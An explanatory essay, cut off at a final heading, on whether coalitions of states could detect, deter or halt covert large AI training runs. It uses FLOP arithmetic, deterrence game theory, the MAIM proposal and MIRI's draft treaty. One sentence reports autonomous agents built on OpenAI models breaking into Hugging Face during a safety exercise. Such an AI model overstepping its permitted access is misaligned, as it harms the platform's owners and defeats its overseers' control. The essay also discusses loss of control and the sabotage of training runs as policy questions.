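# Can coalitions deter or stop covert large AI training runs, and when is intervention still feasible?

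## What a covert training run is and what stopping one would require

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. It takes days to months and, for the most capable models, uses thousands of specialised chips. A covert training run is a large one that its operator hides from states that would object to it or are entitled to know about it.

Most interest in the subject comes from people who think some future model could be so dangerous, or so useful to a rival, that states should limit who trains what. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, lists the main fears: losing control of the system, misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime. The team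 thinks building superintelligence soon would likely result in human extinction, though many researchers disagree. The enforcement problem is the same whoever is right, because any limit on training gives somebody a reason to train in secret. A coalition (a group of states that agree on the limit and act together against violators) then has to discover the project and act in time.

### How a large model comes about

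A developer first needs chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes, according to MIRI's *Summary* of an international agreement it drafted in 2025. Proposals to limit AI tend to begin with hardware because no later stage has so few suppliers.

The chips then need a building with power, cooling and fast connections between them. One H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking. Ten thousand H100s therefore need well over ten megawatts, about as much as a small town uses.

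Next, researchers run experiments, training many small models to learn which data, designs and settings work. Each experiment needs few chips, but together they may use as much computing as the main run. They mostly produce know-how, which is kept in code and in people's heads.

In the main run, the chips process an enormous body of text. The model is a long list of numbers called weights. At each step, the software compares the model's guess at the next fragment of text with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly. The chips have to share these adjustments constantly, so developers usually place the chips close together, which makes the main run the hardest stage to disguise. Chips also fail often, so the software regularly saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint.

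Further training makes the raw model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward success. This stage used to be a small addition to the main run but has become a large expense. Much of the work is generating attempts, which chips in separate places can do with little communication between them, so this stage is easier to spread across sites than the main run.

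The developer then uses the model internally for testing, writing code and research on the next model. Finally, it releases the model, either by selling access online or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

From the main training run onwards, the valuable thing is a file containing the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a courier could carry it out on a portable drive. Running one copy takes perhaps a server or a few, but running a hundred thousand copies takes a data centre. Chips therefore matter for training the model and for running it at scale, but not for moving it in between.

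Risk can also begin before a model is released. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise.

### Measuring a run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of them measures the size of a run. The usual estimate multiplies three things:

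FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments processed

The factor of six comes from two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. At the precision common in training, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 contributes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days.

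A compute threshold is a limit, in FLOP or chips, above which training must be reported or is forbidden. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify regulators of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's proposal is far stricter. It would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP, ban further training above 10^23, and ban any training above 10^24. It would also require clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to move into monitored facilities. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 there were about 30.

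The threshold largely determines how much hardware a cheat has to hide. On the figures above, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s, or about $100 million of chips at MIRI's very rough price of $500,000 for 16. A run of 10^24 FLOP, which would already be illegal under the draft, takes about 320 H100s, which fit in forty ordinary eight-chip servers. Evidence that a coalition could detect a frontier project does not show that it could detect this smaller run.

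By the same arithmetic, the 16-chip limit is only partly effective. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be of much use. But it would pass the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in about six months, so someone who had stolen or downloaded a strong model's weights could break that limit with unmonitored chips.

A threshold set in FLOP also becomes outdated, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. MIRI proposes letting a technical body revise the numbers and also restricting some research, but policing research is much more intrusive than counting chips.

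### Who is hiding, and from whom

The simplest case is a state that signs an agreement and cheats. It has declared its data centres and perhaps let inspectors count its chips, so the coalition has a baseline to check against. The state hides the training run either at an undeclared site or at a declared one under a false description. If the coalition finds the run, it can cite a breach of the agreement, which presumably sets out how to respond.

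A state that never signed an agreement does not break one by training in secret. Nobody has counted its chips, and it may be hiding the work for ordinary military or commercial reasons. The coalition has to rely on spies, satellites and suppliers' records, and it has a weaker legal basis for intervening. MIRI's draft agreement would not require members to enforce the ban on outsiders, only to help with reasonable measures or not obstruct them. There may be no agreement at all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world in which rival states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In that world, a covert run is one that a rival would attack if it knew about it.

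A company may also hide work from its own government, which has powers that no foreign coalition has. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, opened an investigation of several AI companies in 2026, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it is likely to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But a government has to suspect something before it uses such powers, and it may have no routine source of information. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for the federal government to examine frontier models before their release. The scheme is voluntary, and it does not cover models that a company keeps internal.

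This matters to a coalition because a member government could deny a violation in good faith. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a planned US–China channel for AI incidents would first require both governments to have domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents. The same must hold for training runs, because a government cannot vouch for runs it does not know about.

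Real cases may well mix these types. A government can shield a company it officially regulates. A company can also rent chips in a third country, so the hardware, the owner and the user fall under three different jurisdictions.

### What it would mean to stop one

To prevent a covert run from starting, a coalition must either keep the developer from getting chips, a site or power, or persuade it that the attempt isn't worth making. This is the cleanest option because no dangerous model exists yet. But it is also when the coalition has the least evidence, since a half-built data centre looks much the same whatever its purpose.

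Halting a run is technically easy when the operator cooperates, as when developers voluntarily paused training in 2026. MIRI proposes giving international monitors the power to pause a declared run that alarms them. A coalition could try to stop a hidden project with diplomatic pressure, a power cutoff, a cyberattack or, at the extreme, a military strike. Any of these can delay the developer, but if a copy of the last checkpoint survives, training can resume from it on other chips. A lasting halt therefore requires controlling the chips as well as interrupting the run.

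Preventing the use of a finished model is harder still, because the coalition would have to find and delete every copy of the weights and could never be sure that it had. It can still take away the chips needed to run the model at scale. That would hold back a developer who wants a hundred thousand automated researchers, but would do little about someone who needs a single copy to help design a weapon.

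*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that mutual threats of sabotage only work if projects are secure enough to keep their weights from terrorists and other non-state actors, yet open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage them. It is unclear whether such a level of security exists, or whether anyone could keep a project at it. According to the paper, visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high at present because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

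Whichever kind of stopping a coalition has in mind, it can only succeed if

detection lag + response time < time from the start of the violation to the feared outcome

Detection lag is the time until the first evidence reaches the coalition. Response time runs from that evidence to an action that takes effect, and includes confirming the evidence and deciding what to do. The intervention window is the time between the first evidence and the event the coalition wants to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a run lasts 90 days, the first evidence arrives on day 40, and the coalition needs 35 days to act. It acts on day 75, which is 15 days before the weights are finished. If it only wants to prevent release, and the developer keeps the model in-house for another 90 days after training, it acts 105 days before the deadline. If better algorithms cut the run to 30 days and the first evidence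 still arrives on day 40, the weights are finished before the coalition learns of the run.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Researchers have proposed coalitions of this kind, but none existed in early December 2026. Neither the United States nor China was known to have accepted a binding international limit on training.

The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the stated purpose is to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The next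 round was set for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place as planned. The aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described beforehand, in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, were to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents; they did not include limits on training.

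Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent the next day, the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would be a real commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought that the modest results of September might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow.

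Inside the United States, the main instrument was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI), a single page that six technology companies signed on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it. The companies met officials again on 3 December and, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, agreed to have an external auditor by the end of December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An auditor with good access might well find an undisclosed run, but the four promises don't limit the size of a run and apply only to the six companies.

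The constraint with legal force was American export control. According to The Straits Times, on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, and Bessent told CNBC that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. These rules affect the first stage of a training project. But the United States imposes them on a rival to stay ahead, while its own companies train without any such limit. China therefore has no reason to help enforce them, and a Chinese developer that gets round them has good reason to keep quiet about how many chips it has.

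## When the threat of enforcement outweighs the prize

A government considering a covert run chooses between a fairly safe option and a gamble. If it complies with the limit, it keeps its present position and any benefits the coalition shares with members. If it cheats, it may gain a model that no rival has, or the coalition may find the project, stop it and impose a penalty. Enforcement deters cheating when the government prefers the safe option.

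### The cheater's calculation

Let G be what the cheater gains from success, L what it loses if the coalition stops and punishes it, and B what it gets from complying. Let q be the chance that the coalition stops the project in time. Cheating brings G with probability 1 − q and costs L with probability q, so the government does better by complying when

B > (1 − q)G − qL

Collecting the terms in q gives q(G + L) > G − B. The threat therefore deters cheating when

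q > (G − B) / (G + L)

Suppose success is worth 100 to a government, the penalty is 100 and compliance is worth 20. To deter the project, the coalition then needs a 40% chance of stopping it (80/200). Raising the penalty to 300 lowers the required chance to 20% (80/400). If the prize is 1,000 and the penalty is still 100, the coalition needs an 89% chance (980/1,100). The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how much a government would value a lead in AI.

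Making compliance more attractive can work as well as increasing the penalty. In the first example, raising B from 20 to 60 also lowers the threshold to 20%, so a coalition might do better to share the benefits of AI than to look for harsher sanctions. But with a prize of 1,000, the same increase only lowers the threshold from 89% to 85%. To get the threshold back to 40% with B at 20, the coalition would need a penalty of 1,450.

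Stopping a project takes timely detection and then action, so q is the product of two chances:

q = chance of timely detection × chance that the coalition then acts

If the cheater expects the coalition to act on only half the projects it detects, the coalition has to detect projects twice as reliably to deter cheating equally well.

| Prize (G) | Penalty (L) | Compliance (B) | Required q | Detection needed if the coalition acts half the time |
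|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 89% | 178%, which is impossible |

In the last row, better surveillance alone can't deter cheating. Even perfect detection would raise q to only 50%, which, with a penalty of 100, deters cheating only for prizes below 140. The coalition would have to become more willing to act or reduce the prize.

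Deterrence depends on the cheater's own estimates of these quantities. A coalition with excellent intelligence that nobody knows about may catch a cheater but won't deter one, while a bluff deters for as long as the cheater believes it. To prove that it can find hidden projects, a coalition may have to reveal how, which helps the next cheater hide. Governments may also disagree widely about G. One that thinks advanced AI will determine the world order is much harder to deter than one that sees it as a useful technology.

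The formula also assumes that the cheater cares only about the average result. A cautious government might hold back at a lower q than the formula requires, while one that thinks it is losing anyway might cheat even at a higher q.

A threat strong enough to deter cheating may still leave the coalition badly exposed if a country cheats anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while each watches for a secret advance by the other. In its example, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country. If the other country detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the resulting race is worth 1.0 to each. Restraint is therefore the better choice when the chance of timely detection exceeds (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Just above that threshold, a calculating government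 complies even though a breakout would succeed about 68% of the time.

With a year to respond, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to uncover a secret project is enough to reach that threshold. Cutting the success rate of breakouts to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would agree to pay for. Gan stresses that his values are illustrative. Still, a coalition that fears a single breach could be catastrophic should probably monitor much more than is needed to make cheating not worthwhile.

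### Punishment, denial and compellence

Deterrence by punishment means threatening a cheater with penalties beyond the failure of the project, such as sanctions. Deterrence by denial means making the project unlikely to succeed, for instance by keeping chips from the cheater or sabotaging the run. The probability of successful enforcement needed to deter a cheater is very different for the two approaches.

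Suppose the coalition wrecks the project and does nothing else. The cheater loses what it spent, say 10, but is otherwise as well off as if it had complied. Its payoff is then 10 instead of −100, and the threshold rises from 40% to 89% (80/90). The less it spent, the closer the threshold gets to 100%. The chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost perhaps $100 million, a loss a large state can easily afford. Denial alone therefore deters only if it is nearly certain to succeed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws on the deterrence literature to argue similarly that denial tends to be more stable and less escalatory than punishment, but may be too weak unless it all but guarantees failure.

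If the coalition also threatens punishment, it can deter a covert run with lower odds of enforcement. But it then has to threaten something outside the AI project, perhaps trade or military assets, and risks a much wider conflict.

It also matters whether a threat comes before or after an act has begun. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. Deterrence aims to keep someone from starting an act, while compellence aims to make them do something, including stopping an act they have already begun. A deterrent threat can stand for years, and the target complies by doing nothing, which it can say it had intended anyway. A compellent threat needs a deadline. The target also has to back down visibly, and it will want assurance that more demands won't follow.

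A coalition that discovers a run in progress has to compel the cheater to stop before the run finishes. By the time the run is discovered, the cheater has paid for the chips and may be weeks from success, and stopping would mean admitting the breach. If admitting it would leave the cheater with −30, rather than the 20 it would have had from complying, the threshold in the first example rises from 40% to 65% (130/200). An amnesty would lower the threshold again, but a government that expects one has less reason to comply in the first place.

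### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest published case that threats of this kind would work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

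Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could invent new weapons faster than anybody else, possibly including ones that defeat nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, every other state would be in danger too. Rivals would see a threat to their survival in both cases and would sabotage the project rather than wait. Hendrycks and his coauthors think rivals could do this because of the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging AI projects. A state that understands this would not bid for dominance. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and say that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers and needs no treaty, only a shared recognition of the facts.

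In terms of the inequality, MAIM combines an enormous G with a claim that q is close to 100%. If the prize is world dominance, the scheme needs q to be that high, so its success depends almost entirely on whether sabotage is as easy as its proponents believe.

They describe a ladder of attacks:

- spying on a developer's staff, messages and sites
- covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often
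- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer might mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault. By one estimate, a data centre built underground to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

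The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise think rivals may want to stay vulnerable, so they want states to agree not to fortify their AI data centres. They also suggest building the sites far from cities, making clear in advance which attacks would follow which provocations, and allowing inspections so that states don't attack data centres that only run chatbots.

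MAIM resembles MAD less than its name implies. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks first to stop a project from finishing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list what made nuclear retaliation dependable, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and weapons almost certain to get through, and find that AI sabotage lacks most of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong standard, because a state can pre-empt a project without having suffered an attack, and the prospect of sabotage discourages a developer even if nobody would ever know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that pre-emption doesn't depend on surviving a first strike. But the attacker still has to recognise the project in time and do it lasting damage, and most of the other objections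 concern those two tasks.

### What rivals could see

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals could follow each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. (Hendrycks edits the magazine, which has published both sides of this debate.) Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. Arnold's example is R1, a strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for much less than comparable American models cost. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington. He adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to catch, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. Spies who learn how far a rival has got may also steal what their own side needs to catch up.

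He thinks a missed breakthrough or a false alarm could be disastrous. A missed breakthrough could let one country dominate. In a false alarm, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and order an attack.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less safe. Suppose a government that obeys the rules still has a 10% chance of suffering the full penalty by mistake. In the first example, complying is then worth 8 instead of 20, and the threshold rises from 40% to 46%. A coalition that lowers its standard of evidence to catch more cheats therefore loses part of the deterrence it gains.

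Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspection and communication would reduce the danger. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the instability, but it does not make detection more likely before those proposals are adopted. Their argument also rests on the frontier projects of 2025, which have billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings. A covert run of 10^25 FLOP would be far smaller, and rivals might not notice it.

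### Where to draw the line

A threat also needs a red line. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and the rival has to decide at which step to act. MIRI treats the lack of a clear red line as MAIM's main weakness. Three of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence concern the red line: nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both sides know where it is. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do.

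Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. MIRI objects that this is the last possible point at which anyone could react, and that the process might go too fast to stop. Even if it takes months, a company could switch from heavily AI-assisted research to fully automated research with no change visible from outside.

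Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. This is a good point, but the same American policy also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 version of the nuclear threat as a reason for China to fear sabotaging American AI. If ambiguity protects the power grid, it may well protect data centres too.

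MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An inspector can count chips, and a state can't easily dispute whether it has ten thousand of them. But such a line would also delay beneficial uses of AI, which MAIM was meant to leave alone. A limit on chips or FLOP has another advantage for a coalition worried about covert runs, because a violation happens before the dangerous model exists.

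### Whether sabotage would be enough

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined state, because it can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers watch performance closely during training and can return to an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI concedes that the sample is limited, and such games mostly reflect what the players already believe.

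Hendrycks and Khoja think this understates how exposed developers are. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They also say sabotage can be useful without ending a project. Each attack shows that the rival is serious and forces the developer to spend money on defences instead of research. If the developer fortifies its sites and refuses to talk, other states learn what it intends.

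A delay of some months could help a coalition that uses the time to negotiate or cut off the supply of chips. But a cheater deciding whether to start will consider whether it can eventually finish, so repeated delays deter it only if they make the effort seem hopeless or too expensive.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to a MAIM threat or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it might as well try. This is again the case of pure denial, in which the threshold approaches 100%. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection at length and reply that the ladder continues upwards. They do not believe a state would press on if it expected the full response. Their reply adds punishment to denial,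 which lowers the threshold, but the threat now depends on the most dangerous steps on the ladder, and a cheater may reasonably doubt that anybody would take them.

RAND researchers also think MAIM could be unstable, because a state acting on poor intelligence might attack too early. They call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Governments would probably also call each other the aggressor, which is a reason to expect escalation. An agreed limit would help, since a coalition could then point to a rule that the cheater had accepted.

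Two of the three RAND authors have since developed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States resilient enough that being second to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) would not be ruinous. Both ideas would lower G, because a state gains less from a breakthrough that its rivals can survive. If resilience cut G from 1,000 to 300, the threshold would fall from 89% to 70% with no improvement in detection. But resilience would do nothing about a system that escaped its developer's control, which is the outcome MIRI fears most.

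The size of the prize is uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney note that capabilities may advance gradually, that rivals may steal the winning model, and that nuclear weapons may keep their value. In an example from Gan's model, a lagging country that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating helps the lagging country in this case only if it can use its temporary lead for something decisive.

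### What game theory adds

RAND's game-theoretic study of the race to AGI models the United States and China as players. Each can develop AGI as fast as possible, for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, or slow down because it judges that the dangers of haste outweigh the benefit of being first. The study finds that the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two countries end up in conflict even though both would gain from cooperation.

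In Gan's model, if the rival pauses, a country's payoff is 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing. If the rival advances, the payoff is 1.0 from advancing and 0.6 from pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although a joint pause would have given each of them 2.5. Monitoring can change this by making a secret advance likely to end in a race, worth 1.0, instead of a breakout, worth 3.2. Even with monitoring, mutual racing remains a stable outcome in the model, so each country still has to believe that the other will choose restraint.

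*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building enforcement into chips so that they block forbidden work, goes further and gives conditions for stability. Its simple game-theory model suggests that an agreement would hold if quick detection kept a defector's chance of winning to 75% or less, if the participants saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in uncoordinated development, and if they did not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the agreement. At those limits, defecting is worth about as much as keeping the agreement if losing is worth nothing, because a 75% chance of winning times a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe times a prize of 1.5 comes to 1.01. The first two conditions look undemanding, but the third rules out a government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world, which is what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say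 the great powers believe.

Most of these models have two players. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, instead considers a population of states and groups that weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, better hardware and algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. More actors then have a reason to acquire it, and enforcement may eventually exceed the governing regime's capacity. A coalition could satisfy the inequality for every major power this year and fail in a few years because it is watching fifty potential cheaters with the resources it once used for two.

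### A cheater that fears its own system

So far G has been the value of a successful run, but a run can succeed technically and still produce a system that its owner can't control. If the cheater takes this risk seriously, it expects a smaller prize, and a weaker threat is enough to deter it.

If the cheater counts losing control as a loss of 1,000 and sees a 10% chance of it, the average gain from a completed run with a prize of 1,000 falls to 800, and the required odds fall only from 89% to 87%. At a 25% chance, the required odds are 80%. The cheater would have to see a chance of about 49% to give up without any threat from outside. If it counts losing control as a loss of 10,000, a 9% chance is enough, so how bad a leader thinks the disaster would be can matter more than how likely it seems.

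Hendrycks and colleagues expect leaders to accept a great deal of risk to avoid falling behind a rival, perhaps even a double-digit chance of losing control. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." But a race does not always make people careless. In 1942, when Manhattan Project scientists still feared that Germany would build a bomb first, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

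Still, fear probably restrains a government less when it doubts that its rivals are holding back too. If it suspects that someone else is secretly training the same kind of system, complying doesn't remove the danger, and B falls along with G. *The Suicide Region* (Tan) asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AGI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, when standard investment theory says that great uncertainty should make them wait. It explains this as a game of pre-emption, in which each side moves early because the other might. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND model of the two countries, finds that adding existential risk can create conditions for cooperation. Both findings can hold if fear leads to restraint only when it is strong and shared.

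In Gan's example, where the prize is modest, the chance of detection needed to deter a government depends heavily on how much it fears catastrophe. He assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone. Raising this to 30%, with everything else unchanged, cuts the required chance of detection from 32% to about 12%. If the risk of catastrophe is above 34%, a secret advance is worth less than compliance, so no deterrence is needed. But governments will estimate this risk differently, and the one most tempted to cheat will tend to be the one most confident, perhaps wrongly, in its own safety measures.

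Fear of catastrophe also affects what the coalition is willing to do. The threat in Gan's model is to resume racing. It is credible because a country that has discovered a breakout gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting, assuming a 40% chance of catastrophe when both race. If that chance were above about 53%, the country would do better to wait, and the cheater could ignore the threat. Sabotage doesn't have this problem, since it reduces the danger instead of adding to it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it started an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

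## Whether a coalition would hold together and carry out its threat

A group of states can threaten a cheater with heavier penalties than any one of them could alone. If one country stops selling it chips, the cheater may find another supplier, but if every supplier stops, it has no one left to buy from. Members can also pool intelligence and split the cost of enforcement. But they have to agree to act. A member may hope the others will cover the cost, want to protect an ally, or be running a secret project of its own. Each of these makes the coalition less likely to act on what it detects.

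### Who pays and who decides

Suppose a coalition of five discovers a project that any one member could shut down, but whichever member did so would lose 60 through reduced trade and retaliation. Stopping the project is worth 30 to each member, or 150 in total. The group would gain 90 overall, but the member that acted would lose 60 and gain only 30. So each member waits for another to act, and nobody shuts the project down.

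Side payments could solve this. If the other four each pay 10 to the member that acts, its cost falls to 20 and it gains 10 overall, while each of them gains 20. But once the project has been stopped, each of the four would rather keep its money, and a member that foresees this won't act.

The five could deal with this temptation through a precommitment. Before anybody cheats, they could agree to share the cost equally, at 12 each, and each put up a bond of 15 that a member forfeits if it refuses. A member that refuses then saves 12 but loses 15, so everyone pays and gains 18. The bond could be money, access to shared data centres, or a domestic law that imposes sanctions automatically. But if the violator is a member's ally, and taking part would cost that member another 40, only a bond above 52 would make it take part.

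The voting rule also matters. Suppose each of the five decides independently, with an 80% chance of supporting action against a real violation and a 10% chance after a false alarm.

| Who has to agree | Chance of action against a real violation | Chance of action after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% |

If a coalition must agree unanimously before it acts, it almost never punishes an innocent party, but two in three violators escape. If any member may act alone, hardly any violators escape, but four in ten false alarms lead to an attack or sanctions. A majority rule does well on both measures, but these figures overstate how well it works because governments share intelligence and allies, and so tend to make the same mistakes.

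### The agreement MIRI drafted

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for such a coalition, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and put clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states could join. They would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. The Council would set policy and the budget, and its members would pay for the coalition's regular work. A technical body under the Council would track chips, supervise permitted training and keep a list of allowed methods. The Council would decide by consensus, and each of its members could veto the technical body's decisions. If a limit turned out to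 be dangerously loose, the head of the technical body could change it at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The limits are based on the models of 2025. The ban at 10^24 FLOP is a third of the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The limit on further training is lower because 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not recall those models, but it could still forbid large modifications. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

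Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would also have to ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run just under the ban's threshold could match one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

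Any member can accuse another of a violation and, if the reply is unsatisfactory, take the matter to the Council, which decides whether a violation occurred. The accuser would not have to prove intent, because the draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Council also needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspicious site, but any single member with credible evidence may act against a violator without the Council's prior agreement, using force as a last resort. The Council reviews the case afterwards.

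It permits members to act against a violator but does not oblige them to, and it has no equivalent of the bond in the example. Because the two leaders pay the running costs, a small state loses little by joining, but whoever imposed a sanction or launched a cyberattack would still bear the cost.

### Alliance or nonproliferation treaty?

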